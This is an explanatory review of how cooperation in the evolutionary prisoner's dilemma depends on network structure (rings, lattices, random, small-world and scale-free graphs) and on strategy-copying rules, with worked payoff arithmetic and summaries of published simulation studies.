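# Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma on scale-free, small-world and random networks

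## The game, the networks and the copying rule

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Biologists, economists and physicists use it as the simplest model for studying why individuals help others at a cost to themselves when those who don't help earn more. In evolutionary game theory, the game is played in a population where each individual carries a strategy, cooperate or defect, instead of reasoning about what to do. Strategies that earn more spread, because their carriers leave more offspring or because others imitate them.

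If everyone in the population is equally likely to meet everyone else, defection takes over completely. But most people and animals interact with only a small circle of others. After Nowak and May's 1992 study of cooperators on a square lattice, and especially from about 2000, physicists and biologists put the game on networks, where each individual plays with and copies only its neighbours. In their simulations, the level of cooperation differed greatly between networks. The two main proposed explanations were clustering, meaning that an individual's neighbours are often neighbours of each other, and inequality in how many neighbours individuals have. Separating their effects takes care because the outcome also depends on the exact payoffs and copying rule.

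### The payoffs

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story in which the police hold two suspects in separate rooms and offer each a shorter sentence for incriminating the other. In the story, cooperating means keeping quiet and defecting means incriminating the other suspect. *Evolutionary game theory* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009), a long review that covers games on networks, uses these payoffs: 3 for each player if both cooperate, 1 for each if both defect, and if only one defects, 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator. Defecting gives a player 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two sensible players therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

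Most network studies set the payoff for mutual cooperation to 1 and the payoff for mutual defection to 0. The two remaining payoffs are the temptation T, which a defector earns against a cooperator, and the sucker's payoff S, which the cooperator earns in the same encounter. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T is above 1 and S is below 0.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Weak version | Donation game |
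|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator meets cooperator | 1 | 1 | b − c |
| Cooperator meets defector | S (below 0) | 0 | −c |
| Defector meets cooperator | T (above 1) | T (above 1) | b |
| Defector meets defector | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weak prisoner's dilemma, which most of the classic papers use, sets S to 0 as well, leaving only T to vary. It is "weak" because a player who faces a defector gets nothing either way and so has no reason to prefer defecting. T usually runs from 1 to 2. Above 2, a cooperator and a defector would together earn more than two cooperators.

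In the donation game, a cooperator incurs a cost c to give the other player a larger benefit b, and a defector does neither. Dividing the payoffs by b − c puts them on the same scale as the other games, with T = b/(b − c) and S = −c/(b − c). For example, if b is 3 and c is 1, T is 1.5 and S is −0.5. The donation game is therefore harsher on cooperators than a weak game with the same temptation, because a cooperator gets −0.5 from each defecting neighbour instead of 0.

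### Why defection wins when everyone meets everyone

Take the weak game in a large well-mixed population, and let x be the fraction of cooperators. A player meets a cooperator with probability x and a defector with probability 1 − x, so the average earnings per game are:

cooperator: x × 1 + (1 − x) × 0 = x

defector: x × T + (1 − x) × 0 = Tx

Since T is above 1, the defector is ahead at every x above zero. The standard way to turn this into a prediction is the replicator equation, in which a strategy grows at a rate proportional to the gap between its earnings and the population's average. For this game it works out to

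dx/dt = −(T − 1) x² (1 − x),

which is negative for any mixture of the two strategies. Cooperators decline until none remain. The decline slows down as they become rare, because defectors with almost nobody left to exploit hardly out-earn them, but it never reverses. A negative S only makes things worse for the cooperators.

Roca and colleagues note that the replicator equation assumes an infinite population, individuals who meet at random or play against everyone, no mutations, and strategy growth that is linear in the payoff difference. On a network, individuals no longer meet at random. A cooperator surrounded by ten cooperators earns 10, a defector surrounded by defectors earns 0, and the population averages x and Tx may not match any individual's payoff. Whether this allows cooperation to survive depends on how cooperators and defectors are arranged on the network.

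### Describing a network

A network consists of nodes, here the individuals, and the links between them. A node's degree is its number of neighbours, and the degree distribution gives the fraction of nodes with each degree. Two networks with a mean degree of 4 can have quite different distributions. Every node in one may have exactly four neighbours, while most nodes in the other may have two or three and a few hubs may have hundreds.

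The clustering coefficient measures how often a node's neighbours are neighbours of each other. A node with k neighbours has k(k − 1)/2 possible links among them, and its own coefficient is the share of those links that exist. Albert and Barabási (2002), in *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, define the coefficient of the whole network as the average over its nodes. An alternative definition counts triangles across the entire network and can give a different value. Newman (2003), in *The structure and function of complex networks*, gives a five-node example in which a central node has four neighbours and only two of them are linked to each other. The central node's coefficient is 1/6, the two linked neighbours have 1 each, and the remaining two have 0, for an average of 13/30, or about 0.43. Counting triangles gives 3/8. Averaging over nodes puts more weight on those with few neighbours,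 which matters most in networks with hubs.

Path length is the number of links on the shortest route between two nodes, averaged over all pairs.

### Building the networks

The regular ring is the simplest network. Its N nodes are arranged in a circle, and each is linked to its k/2 nearest nodes on either side, so every node has degree k. The ring is highly clustered because a node's neighbours sit close together. Its clustering coefficient is 3(k − 2)/(4(k − 1)), which is one half for k = 4 and approaches three quarters for large k. (Newman and some others write k for the number of neighbours on each side, so the degree in their formulas is 2k.) Paths are long, averaging about 1,250 steps in a ring of 10,000 nodes of degree 4.

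In a random regular graph, every node has the same degree, k, but the links are placed at random. One way to make such a graph is to start from a ring or a lattice and repeatedly pick two links, A–B and C–D, and replace them with A–D and C–B. Each swap leaves all four nodes with as many neighbours as before. After enough swaps the original order is gone, and a large network has hardly any triangles. Szabó and Fáth (2007), in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, point out that the graph then looks locally like a tree, with branches that don't rejoin nearby. Comparing the ring with this graph is one of the cleanest comparisons in this field, because clustering and path length change while degree stays the same.

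In an Erdős-Rényi graph, every pair of nodes has the same probability of being linked, independently of every other pair. The clustering coefficient equals that probability, since two neighbours of the same node are no more likely to be linked than any other two nodes. For 10,000 nodes and a mean degree of 4, it is about 0.0004. Average path length is roughly log N divided by the log of the mean degree, or between six and seven steps for a network of this size and mean degree. Degrees follow a Poisson distribution, so they vary only modestly. About 2 per cent of nodes have no neighbours and can never play, and only about one such network in five has a node with 15 or more neighbours.

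Watts-Strogatz networks lie between the ring and the random graphs. Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz started from a ring and, with probability q for each link, moved one end to a node chosen at random, without allowing self-links or duplicate links. The moved links act as shortcuts across the ring, and a few are enough to make paths much shorter. On the ring of 10,000 nodes with degree 4, setting q to 0.01 moves about 200 of the 20,000 links. The average path then drops from 1,250 steps to under 40, according to an approximate formula in Newman's review. Clustering falls far more slowly, in proportion to (1 − q)³, so it is still close to one half at q = 0.01 and about 0.36 at q = 0.1. Researchers call a network with short paths and high clustering a small world.

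Moving one end of a link takes a neighbour from one node and gives it to another, so rewiring makes degrees unequal as it lowers clustering. This makes it harder to isolate the effect of either change. The inequality is mild, since each node keeps at least k/2 links and, even at q = 1, the variance of the degrees is only about half that of an Erdős-Rényi graph with the same mean. The remedy is to rewire by swapping pairs of links, as for the random regular graph, and to stop partway. Szabó and Fáth describe a version that starts from a square lattice, which they call a regular small-world network.

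Unlike the random and small-world networks, scale-free networks have real hubs. The fraction of nodes with degree k falls off as a power of k, much more slowly than in a Poisson distribution. Barabási and Albert (1999), in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*, found such distributions in data on film actors who had appeared together, links between web pages and citations between scientific papers. To explain them, they proposed a model in which the network starts with a handful of nodes and each new node links to m different existing nodes. The probability of linking to a given node is proportional to that node's degree, a rule they named preferential attachment.

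Newman describes a way to program preferential attachment. The program keeps a list in which each node appears as many times as it has neighbours, and picks an entry at random to decide which node gets the new link. If four nodes have degrees 2, 1, 1 and 3, the list is 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, and the fourth node gets the link with probability 3/7. Each link a node gains adds another copy of it to the list, so nodes with more links tend to gain new ones faster.

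Since each link adds to the degree of two nodes, the mean degree settles at 2m. The fraction of nodes with degree k falls roughly as 1/k³, whatever m is. With m = 2 and 10,000 nodes, half the nodes have only two neighbours and about 250 have 15 or more. The Erdős-Rényi graph above, which has the same mean degree of 4, would probably have no nodes with that many. A node's degree depends mostly on when it joined. Barabási and Albert calculated that its expected degree grows with the square root of the network's current age divided by the network's age when the node joined. By step 10,000, a node that joined at step 2,500 has about 4 neighbours on average, one that joined at step 100 has 20, and the very first nodes have roughly 200.

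Barabási and Albert also tried growth without preferential attachment, with each new node choosing its neighbours at random from the existing nodes. Degrees then follow an exponential distribution instead of a power law. Old nodes still have more neighbours than young ones, but very large hubs are practically absent, so uniform attachment is a useful comparison for experiments on cooperation.

Clustering in the Barabási-Albert model vanishes as the network gets large. *Highly Clustered Complex Networks in the Configuration Model* (2019) contrasts this weakness with real networks. Several authors have proposed variants that keep the power law and add triangles. In one by Dorogovtsev and colleagues, which Szabó and Fáth describe, each new node picks an existing link at random and attaches to both of its ends. This creates at least one triangle per step and keeps the clustering coefficient near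 0.5. It also favours well-connected nodes without an explicit rule, because a node with more links is more likely to be at one end of a randomly chosen link.

The last recipe is the configuration model, which takes the degrees as given and randomises everything else. The researcher gives each node as many loose ends as it should have neighbours, then joins loose ends in random pairs until none remain. If every node gets the same number, the result is a random regular graph again. If the numbers come from a Barabási-Albert network, the new network has the same hubs, with the same number of neighbours each, but no history of growth. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems*, a 2024 text, stresses that preferential-attachment networks have many features beyond their power law and differ significantly from random graphs with the same kind of degree distribution. Old nodes in a grown network, for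 instance, had few others to link to when they arrived. If there is a lot of cooperation on a Barabási-Albert network, the cause could be the hubs or the way growth has wired them together, and running the same game on the configuration model is a way to find out which.

In a randomly wired network, a node with k links is k times as likely to lie at the end of a randomly chosen link as a node with one link. A node's neighbours therefore have more links, on average, than nodes in general. In an Erdős-Rényi graph with mean degree 4, the average neighbour has degree 5, and the gap is much wider in networks with hubs. An individual that considers copying a random neighbour will therefore land on a hub more often than if it chose from the whole network at random.

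### One generation of a simulation

A typical run starts with half the nodes as cooperators and half as defectors, in random positions. Each generation then goes like this:

1. Every node plays one game with each of its neighbours. It uses the same strategy against all of them, since it has no way to cooperate with some and defect against others.
2. Every node adds up what it has earned.
3. Every node picks one neighbour at random and compares totals.
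4. If the neighbour earned more, the node may copy the neighbour's strategy.

Earnings go back to zero and the next generation begins. Only the strategies carry over, so there are no reputations and no retaliation against past defectors. Most of these studies use synchronous updating, in which all the nodes update their strategies at the same moment, based on the same round of games. The alternative is to update one randomly chosen node at a time, with N updates counting as one generation. Szabó and Fáth consider this more realistic for many social systems, where people change their behaviour independently.

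Under proportional imitation, also called the replicator rule, the probability that node x copies the higher-earning neighbour y is

p = (P_y − P_x) / (k_max × (T − S)),

where P_x and P_y are the two totals and k_max is the larger of the two degrees. If y earned the same or less, p is zero. The denominator is there to keep p from exceeding 1: no node can earn more than T per link or less than S per link, so the gap between the two totals can never be larger than k_max × (T − S).

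In the weak game with T = 1.5, a defector of degree 4 that has earned 1.5 must have exactly one cooperating neighbour. Suppose that neighbour has degree 10 and has earned 6, from six cooperating neighbours of its own. If the defector draws this neighbour for the comparison, the payoff gap is 4.5, the denominator is 10 × 1.5 = 15, and the defector becomes a cooperator with probability 4.5/15 = 0.3. It draws this neighbour only one time in four, and the other three are defectors, so its overall chance of becoming a cooperator in this generation is 0.3/4 = 0.075. The cooperator will not copy this defector, because a node never copies a neighbour that earned less.

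Dividing by the larger degree makes hubs slow to change when they compare themselves with neighbours of low degree, even when the hubs are doing badly. If a hub with 200 neighbours has earned nothing and draws a defector of degree 4 that has earned the maximum of 6, it copies the defector with probability 6/300, or 0.02. If the hub had only four neighbours, the probability would be 1.

The argument for proportional imitation is that it reproduces the replicator equation when there is no network. In a well-mixed population with a fraction x of cooperators playing the weak game, a cooperator draws a defector with probability 1 − x and copies it with probability proportional to the difference in earnings, (T − 1)x. Defectors never copy cooperators. Multiplying by x gives a loss of (T − 1)x²(1 − x), the same as in the replicator equation apart from a constant that sets the speed. Roca and colleagues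 argue that this is the only rule with which a simulation strictly measures the effect of the network. With any other rule, both the network and the rule depart from the replicator equation, and it's hard to tell which produced the result.

### Other copying rules

Many studies use other rules, and the choice can change the outcome on the same network. Under the copy-the-best rule, or unconditional imitation, each node adopts the strategy of whichever node had the highest payoff among itself and its neighbours. Nowak and May used this rule in their lattice study. It involves no chance, except possibly in breaking ties, so the initial arrangement of strategies determines how the population evolves.

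With the Fermi rule, whose name and formula come from statistical physics, a node again picks a random neighbour, but copies it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(P_y − P_x))), where β sets how much earnings count. At β = 0 the node copies with probability 0.5, whatever the earnings. At β = 1 it copies a neighbour who earned one unit more with probability 0.73, and for very large β it practically always copies a higher earner and never a lower one. At any finite β the node may copy a neighbour who did worse, which cannot happen under proportional imitation. Szabó and Fáth write the same formula with K = 1/β and treat K as noise. When β is so small that earnings barely affect the probability, selection is called weak, and mathematicians can solve this case without a simulation more often than any other.

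In death-birth updating, a random individual dies and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place with a copy of themselves. Each neighbour's chance is proportional to its fitness, which depends on what it earned. Roca and colleagues use a version in which the individual itself is also a candidate, so it can keep its own strategy. Both versions go by the same name, so it's worth checking which one a paper means. Here too, a low earner can win the place, but less often than a high earner.

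Economists often prefer the best-response rule, under which a player chooses the strategy with the highest payoff against its neighbours' current strategies. This rule involves no copying, and its result in a prisoner's dilemma is predictable because the best response is to defect.

### What it means for cooperation to persist

Researchers measure the long-run fraction of cooperators in each simulation, and most papers plot it against T. They leave out the first generations because the random starting arrangement takes time to settle, and cooperation often drops sharply before it recovers, if it recovers at all. Roca and colleagues ran simulations with 10,000 nodes for 10,000 generations and averaged the fraction of cooperators over the last 1,000. They then averaged the results of 100 such simulations for each choice of payoffs. Every type of network except the ring is generated partly at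 random, so researchers also average over several networks of each type in case one is unusual.

In these studies, cooperation persists in the long run if cooperators are still there, at a fairly steady level, after a transient that the researchers judge to be long enough. With copying and no mutation, a strategy that has died out can't come back, so a population of all cooperators or all defectors stays that way. Under rules that involve chance, a finite population will generally reach one of these two states eventually. But Szabó and Fáth note that the waiting time grows very rapidly with population size, and for 10,000 nodes it can be far longer than anyone simulates.

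A curve of average cooperation against T also hides how much individual runs differ. A value of 0.5 can mean that half the nodes cooperate in every run, or that everyone cooperates in half the runs and nobody does in the rest.

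## Clusters of cooperators where everyone has equally many neighbours

Cooperators can survive on a network by forming clusters. A cooperator surrounded by cooperators earns the payoff for mutual cooperation in every game, while defectors surrounded mostly by defectors gain little from defecting. Martin Nowak and Robert May demonstrated this in 1992 with a simple simulation, and basic arithmetic explains most of its results.

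Their players occupied the squares of a 200 by 200 grid. A modelling tutorial, *Part III. Spatial interactions on a grid*, sets out the design step by step. Each player plays the weak prisoner's dilemma with its eight neighbours and once with itself, and adds up the payoffs. All players then apply the copy-the-best rule simultaneously. When T is 1.85 and the population starts with 90 per cent cooperators, placed at random, clusters of cooperators and defectors keep growing, colliding and breaking apart. The share of cooperators fluctuates around 0.318 for most starting arrangements, whereas in a well-mixed population with these payoffs it would fall to zero.

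The game against oneself is an odd feature that favours cooperators, since it gives each of them an extra 1 and defectors nothing. Szabó and Fáth compare simulations with and without it, and cooperators survive in both, but only up to a lower T without it.

### The edge of a cluster

Nothing changes deep inside a cluster, because everyone there has only cooperators to copy. The edge decides whether the cluster grows. The sums are easiest on a ring where each node has two neighbours on either side. Suppose a long block of cooperators meets a long block of defectors:

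| Node | Cooperating neighbours | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Third cooperator from the edge | 4 | 4 |
| Second cooperator | 3 | 3 |
| Edge cooperator | 2 | 2 |
| First defector | 2 | 2T |
| Second defector | 1 | T |

The first defector earns 2T, and the most successful of its four neighbours, the second cooperator, earns 3. Under copy-the-best, the first defector therefore switches to cooperation when T is below 1.5, and the block grows. It grows by only one node per generation at each end, because the second defector's most successful neighbour is the first defector.

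When T is between 1.5 and 2, the edge of the block does not move. The first defector earns 2T, more than any of its cooperating neighbours, so it keeps defecting. The two cooperators nearest the edge keep cooperating because both are neighbours of the third cooperator, which earns 4, more than 2T. Above T = 2, the first defector also earns more than the third cooperator, and the block loses two nodes per generation at each end.

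A block of four cooperators surrounded by defectors is long enough to start growing when T is below 1.5, since the middle two earn 3 each. A block of three disappears in one generation, because each cooperator earns 2 while the defectors beside them earn 2T. For T between 1.5 and 2, a block needs five cooperators to avoid shrinking. A random start with half cooperators on a ring of 10,000 nodes contains roughly 300 runs of four or more, though some of these will be taken over by defectors who are also exploiting other cooperators nearby.

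Growing blocks of cooperators don't eliminate defection. A lone defector among cooperators earns 4T, more than anyone else, so all four of its neighbours copy it. The five defectors then mostly face each other, and if T is below 1.5 their number falls to three, then to one, and the cycle starts again. Szabó and Fáth describe the same cycle on the eight-neighbour lattice without self-play, where for T between 1 and 1.4 a lone defector grows into a three-by-three block and then shrinks back to a single site.

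On that lattice, a cooperator on a straight edge has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5, a cooperator in the row behind earns 8, and a defector across the edge earns 3T. Cooperators advance when T is below 5/3, and defectors advance only when T is above 8/3. Playing against oneself raises these limits to 2 and 3, so cooperators gained ground along straight edges in Nowak and May's run with T = 1.85. But a defector at the protruding corner of a block of defectors has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5 × 1.85 = 9.25, while a fully surrounded cooperator earns only 9. Defectors therefore spread from corners while cooperators advance along straight edges, and the population stays near the point where the two invasions balance. Szabó and Fáth find this balance for T between 1.8 and 2 with self-play.

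A negative sucker's payoff makes it harder for cooperators to hold the edge of a block. In the donation game on the ring, the second cooperator's payoff is 3b − 4c and the first defector's is 2b, so the block grows only if b > 4c. The condition happens to be the same for a straight edge on the eight-neighbour lattice without self-play.

### Ragged edges under proportional imitation

All these sums rely on everyone copying the best neighbour, which makes edges advance or retreat in step. Under proportional imitation each node looks at one random neighbour, and copies it only with some probability. Take the same edge on the ring with T = 1.3, where copy-the-best would make the block grow. Three changes are possible in the next generation:

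- The first defector copies the second cooperator, with probability 1.9 per cent.
- The edge cooperator copies the first defector, with probability 2.9 per cent.
- The second defector, which earned only 1.3, copies the edge cooperator, with probability 3.4 per cent.

The last of these is the most likely. It leaves the first defector with three cooperating neighbours, so that defector now earns 3.9, even though the change looks like a gain for cooperation. Those neighbours earn 3, 3 and 1, so any of them may copy the defector, but it will not copy them. According to EvoLudo, a website of interactive simulations, clusters can generally expand along straight boundaries but are vulnerable at corners and along ragged boundaries. A rule that involves chance keeps making the boundary ragged.

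Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco ran proportional imitation on rings in 2005, as a baseline for their work on scale-free networks. Cooperators survived only for T slightly above 1, and the plot of these runs stops at T = 1.15. Szabó and Fáth report from the same work that the range of T in which cooperators survive narrows as the degree rises from 4, and disappears at a degree of about 64. The range also disappears below degree 4. On a ring with one neighbour on each side, a cooperator at a boundary earns at most 1 and the defector facing it earns at least T, so no defector has a more successful cooperator to copy.

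High degree makes cooperation harder because a large neighbourhood resembles the population as a whole. If half the nodes, chosen at random, start as cooperators, a node with 4 neighbours has a 31 per cent chance that at least three quarters of them cooperate. For a node with 64 neighbours, the chance is about 1 in 26,000. With that many neighbours, almost every node faces the same mixture of strategies, as in a well-mixed population, and defectors earn more nearly everywhere. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010) reviews calculations for weak selection and death-birth updating in which the network's effect also shrinks as degree rises. A network where everyone has degree k multiplies the weight of payoffs between players with the same strategy by (k + 1)/(k − 1), which is 1.67 at degree 4 and 1.03 at degree 64, compared with 1 in a large well-mixed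 population.

### Lattices and random graphs with the same degree

A lattice differs from a well-mixed population in at least two ways. Each individual has only a few fixed partners, and those partners are often neighbours of each other. Comparing the lattice with a random regular graph of the same degree separates the effects of these two differences, because the random graph shares only the first feature with the lattice.

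Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, made this comparison at three degrees. The square lattice with four neighbours has no triangles. The triangular lattice, with six neighbours, has a clustering coefficient of 0.4, and the square lattice with eight neighbours, which includes diagonals, has a coefficient of 0.43. Roca and colleagues tested every network on a grid of 1,681 games, with T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1.

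Under copy-the-best, the four-neighbour lattice and the random graph gave very similar results, and outcomes changed at the same payoffs. At degrees 6 and 8, the lattices sustained clearly more cooperation than the random graphs, including in the prisoner's dilemma. The random graphs helped cooperators a little in the prisoner's dilemma, and Roca and colleagues add in their 2009 review that this help shrinks as the degree rises. So having a few fixed partners helps a little, but most of the benefit of the larger lattices comes with their triangles.

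Under proportional imitation, the effect on the prisoner's dilemma was negligible on every one of these networks. Triangles still mattered, but mainly in the stag hunt, a game with T below 1 and S below 0, in which the best reply to a cooperator is to cooperate. This result is compatible with the survival of cooperators on Santos and Pacheco's rings, because Roca and colleagues averaged over all prisoner's dilemmas with S between −1 and 0. Most of these are much harsher than the weak game, so any benefit confined to a small region near S = 0 and T = 1 nearly vanishes in the average. Their review does show such a benefit close to the weak game on the eight-neighbour lattice, which stops helping cooperators at a T of about 1.15 under proportional imitation and about 1.7 under copy-the-best.

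They do contradict the claim in Hauert's *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games* (2002) that its results were almost independent of the copying rule. The paper also concluded that space promotes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma "for a small but important parameter range", and that range is hardly in dispute. Roca and colleagues object that Hauert stopped the simulations after 48 generations, on a 51 by 51 lattice, when populations of that size need well over 1,000 generations to reach a steady state. The objection is serious because a population still losing cooperators at generation 48 would look more cooperative than it ends up.

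The comparison also settles an older disagreement. Cohen, Riolo and Axelrod found in 2001 that random graphs supported cooperation as well as lattices of the same degree. They concluded that cooperation depends on meeting the same partners repeatedly, not on clustering. Ifti and colleagues later concluded that clustering keeps cooperation high, and Tomassini and colleagues also found it important in a related game, the snowdrift game, where S is above 0. Roca and colleagues point out that Cohen and colleagues had used lattices of degree 4, while the other two groups had used lattices of degree 8. The degree-4 lattice has no triangles and therefore no clustering, so Cohen and colleagues could not have detected an effect of clustering.

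Triangles help new cooperators survive. In a network without triangles, a defector that copies a successful cooperator may have no other cooperating neighbour. It then earns 1 in the next round, while the defectors around it each earn at least T by exploiting it. In a network with triangles, the new cooperator shares some neighbours with the cooperator it copied. These shared neighbours are probably cooperators, since the copied cooperator's high payoff came from cooperating neighbours. The new cooperator then starts with several cooperating partners and is more likely to last.

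### Triangles that overlap

More triangles in a network don't always lead to more cooperation. *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices* (Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki, 2005) compares three structures in which every node has four neighbours. The first is the square lattice, which has a clustering coefficient of 0. The second, with a coefficient of 1/2, consists of groups of four nodes that are all neighbours of each other, and each node has one further link to a node in another group. The third is the kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles that meet at their corners, which has a coefficient of 1/3.

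They used the weak game and the Fermi rule, updated one node at a time, and looked for the highest T at which cooperators survive. The tightly knit groups behaved almost the same as the square lattice, even though the groups had the most clustering and the square lattice had none. On both, this T fell to 1 as the noise K went to zero, so cooperators died out in any prisoner's dilemma. On the kagome lattice, it rose to 1.5.

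The groups of four fail because fully cooperative groups can disappear but never form, so cooperators gradually run out of places where they are safe. Without noise, nodes only copy neighbours that earned more. Suppose everyone in one group cooperates and everyone in the next group defects. The defector linked to the cooperating group may copy its neighbour there, but it then earns only 1, while the three defectors in its own group earn T each. None of them will copy it, and it soon switches back. A group with a single defector can't become fully cooperative either, because that defector earns at least 3T and no cooperator next to it earns more than 3.

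On the kagome lattice, each node belongs to two triangles. If one triangle cooperates and every other node defects, the cooperators earn 2 each and the defectors next to them earn T, so one of these defectors may switch. The new cooperator earns only 1 and may switch back, as in the group of four. The cooperator it copied now has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3. The third member of the triangle they share is still a defector and earns 2T. If T is below 1.5, that defector can copy the cooperator earning 3 before the new cooperator switches back. The second triangle is then complete, and its two new members earn 2 each and can spread cooperation to the next triangles.

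Szabó and colleagues conjecture that, without noise, cooperation needs triangles that overlap in an unbroken chain across the whole network. In the groups of four, the triangles overlap only within each group, and the single links between groups break the chain. The conjecture fits their early simulations on other structures, in which cooperation survived at low noise on the triangular lattice and the eight-neighbour square lattice, but not on the honeycomb or cubic lattices, which have no triangles. The chain does not need a regular spatial layout. *Cooperation in noisy case* studies a random regular graph of degree 4 built from triangles that share single nodes, and Szabó and Fáth report that at low noise such random structures have more cooperators than the kagome lattice.

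Noise changes how the networks rank. On the square lattice, moderate noise lets cooperators survive up to a T of about 1.07, because nodes occasionally copy a neighbour that earns less, which lets cooperators get past positions where they would otherwise be stuck. On the kagome lattice, noise only hurts cooperation. When noise is strong, all the structures of degree 4 behave similarly, though ordinary random regular graphs do slightly better.

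In their 2009 review, Roca and colleagues accept that the groups of four limit their own conclusion, and call it "anything but general". The ring with two neighbours on each side also limits the conjecture about overlapping triangles. Its clustering coefficient is 1/2 and its triangles overlap all the way round, yet preliminary simulations by Szabó and colleagues indicate that the highest T at which cooperators survive falls to 1 as the noise approaches zero. They treat the ring as an exception because it has only one dimension. Under copy-the-best, however, blocks of cooperators on this ring grow for any T below 1.5.

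## What rewiring to a small-world network changes

Rewiring a ring breaks up some of the triangles that protect clusters of cooperators and creates shortcuts between distant parts of the ring. Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz tried the prisoner's dilemma on small-world networks in the work that introduced these networks. Newman's 2000 review, *Models of the Small World*, reports that cooperation arose less often there than on a regular lattice. Masuda and Aihara (2003), in *Spatial prisoner's dilemma optimally played in small-world networks*, summarise Watts's later simulations, in which cooperators survived among defectors while clustering was high enough and died out once the rewiring probability q passed a critical value.

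But Watts's players remembered earlier rounds. Some used versions of tit-for-tat, which copies a partner's last move, and others used win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats a move after a good payoff and switches after a bad one. Unlike cooperators in the one-shot game, these players can stop cooperating with a defector, so Watts's results don't show how shortcuts affect cooperation in the one-shot game.

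### A peak of defectors near q = 0.1

In *Social games in a social network* (2001), Abramson and Kuperman had 1,000 players on rewired rings play the weak game under the copy-the-best rule. After each round, one randomly chosen player flipped strategy, because the population froze without some disturbance. At a mean degree of 4 and T = 1.2, about 20 per cent of the players defected on both regular and very random networks, but nearly 40 per cent defected on networks in between, at q near 0.1.

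A few shortcuts can reduce cooperation, and this may be because they stop clusters of cooperators from growing. At T = 1.2, a long block of cooperators on the original ring grows because the first defector beside it earns only 2.4 and copies a cooperator that earns 3. If a shortcut links this defector to a cooperator far away, the defector earns 3.6, more than either of the cooperators beside it, and keeps defecting. The block then stops growing, although the distant cooperator keeps cooperating because it has neighbours that earn 4.

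Abramson and Kuperman conjecture that cooperators survive in small, compact groups on the ring, and that a little rewiring spreads these groups out and gives them more defecting neighbours. More rewiring may help because the many long-range links connect scattered cooperators again, so they can support each other.

Their results at other degrees fit this explanation less well. At a mean degree of 6 there was a slight dip instead of a peak, with fewer defectors on small-world networks than at either extreme of q. At 8 there was a small peak again, and from 10 upwards the share of defectors changed in only one direction as q rose. They found the dip only at T = 1.2 and could not explain it. At other values of T, networks of degree 6 behaved like those of degree 4.

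One possible reason is that T = 1.2 allows ties at degree 6. A defector with five cooperating neighbours earns 5 × 1.2 = 6, the same as a cooperator with six. When a player's most successful neighbours are tied, the rule picks one at random, so results at exactly this T may differ from those slightly above or below it. The dip was small and came from ten runs, so it is weak evidence that small worlds help cooperators at degree 6.

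### Are the shortcuts responsible, or the unequal degrees?

Ordinary Watts-Strogatz rewiring also makes degrees unequal. At q = 0.1 and a mean degree of 4, about three in ten nodes no longer have four neighbours. When players compare total payoffs, those with more neighbours can earn more. At T = 1.2, nobody on the original ring can earn more than 4.8, but after rewiring a defector with six cooperating neighbours earns 7.2 and a cooperator with six earns 6. The extra defectors at q = 0.1 could therefore be due to the shortcuts, the lost triangles or a few well-connected players.

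Masuda and Aihara removed this ambiguity by keeping every player's degree fixed while they rewired. They used 3,600 players with eight neighbours each, starting either from a ring or from a 60 by 60 lattice, and again the copy-the-best rule and the weak game. When 98 per cent of the players started as cooperators, the outcome fell into three ranges of T:

- Below about 1.3, nearly everyone ended up cooperating, whatever q was.
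- From about 1.3 to 2.3, the number of cooperators depended heavily on q, and more of them survived on networks with more clustering.
- Above about 2.3, cooperators died out on every network.

Payoffs at the edge of a cluster help explain why the same rewiring can be harmless at one T and damaging at another. On a ring of degree 8, the first defector beside a long block of cooperators has four cooperating neighbours, and the most successful of these earns 7. At T = 1.1 the defector earns 4.4, so it switches to cooperation. It would still switch if rewiring replaced two of its defecting neighbours with cooperators, because it would earn only 6.6. At T = 1.7 it earns 6.8, just under 7. One more cooperating neighbour raises this to 8.5, more than any cooperator with eight neighbours can earn, so the defector's neighbours all defect in the next round.

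So shortcuts can harm cooperators under copy-the-best even when everyone has the same number of neighbours. The cause of Abramson and Kuperman's small peak at degree 8 is less clear. They found it at T = 1.2, where Masuda and Aihara saw almost no dependence on q with equal degrees. Unequal degrees or random flips may have caused the peak, since the fixed-degree simulations had neither.

*Epidemic spreading and cooperation dynamics on homogeneous small-world networks* (Santos, Rodrigues and Pacheco, 2005) compares small worlds in which every node has the same degree with ordinary Watts-Strogatz networks that are otherwise very similar. The small-world effect and the inequality of degrees had opposite effects on cooperation, so the result on an ordinary small world doesn't show how strong each one is. Rewiring at fixed degree reduced cooperation in Masuda and Aihara's simulations, and well-connected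 nodes can help cooperators by spreading their strategy to many neighbours, so the unequal degrees probably raised cooperation while the small-world effect lowered it.

### Clustering sets the level, path length sets the speed

Masuda and Aihara found that fewer cooperators survived after rewiring. They also measured how fast the population settled, which rewiring affected differently. Their ring has a clustering coefficient of 9/14, or 0.64, and an average path of about 225 steps. Complete rewiring reduces these to about 0.002 and four steps. Light rewiring shortens the paths but leaves most of the clustering.

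At T = 1.7, with half the players cooperating at first, the share of cooperators fell sharply as defectors exploited those with too few cooperating neighbours. The tight clusters of cooperators that survived then grew. They grew fastest on the most rewired networks, but cooperation reached its highest level on the ring. Small worlds settled quickly at a level slightly below the ring's, but no value of q gave both the ring's level and a fast approach to it.

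Masuda and Aihara call this "quasi-optimal" and suggest it might help explain why real social networks are small worlds. Their suggestion depends on speed being worth some lost cooperation, and on T being in the middle range. Defection took over at T = 3, and cooperation took over at T = 1.1. In both cases the winning strategy spread like an infection from which nobody recovers, and shortcuts only made it reach everyone sooner.

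The trade-off also appeared when only 1 per cent of the players cooperated at the start, provided they were in blocks of nine adjacent nodes instead of being placed at random. It persisted with a moderate amount of randomness in the copying rule, although cooperators then needed a lower T to reach the same level. The effects were stronger on the ring than on the lattice, because the lattice starts with less clustering and shorter paths, so rewiring changes it less.

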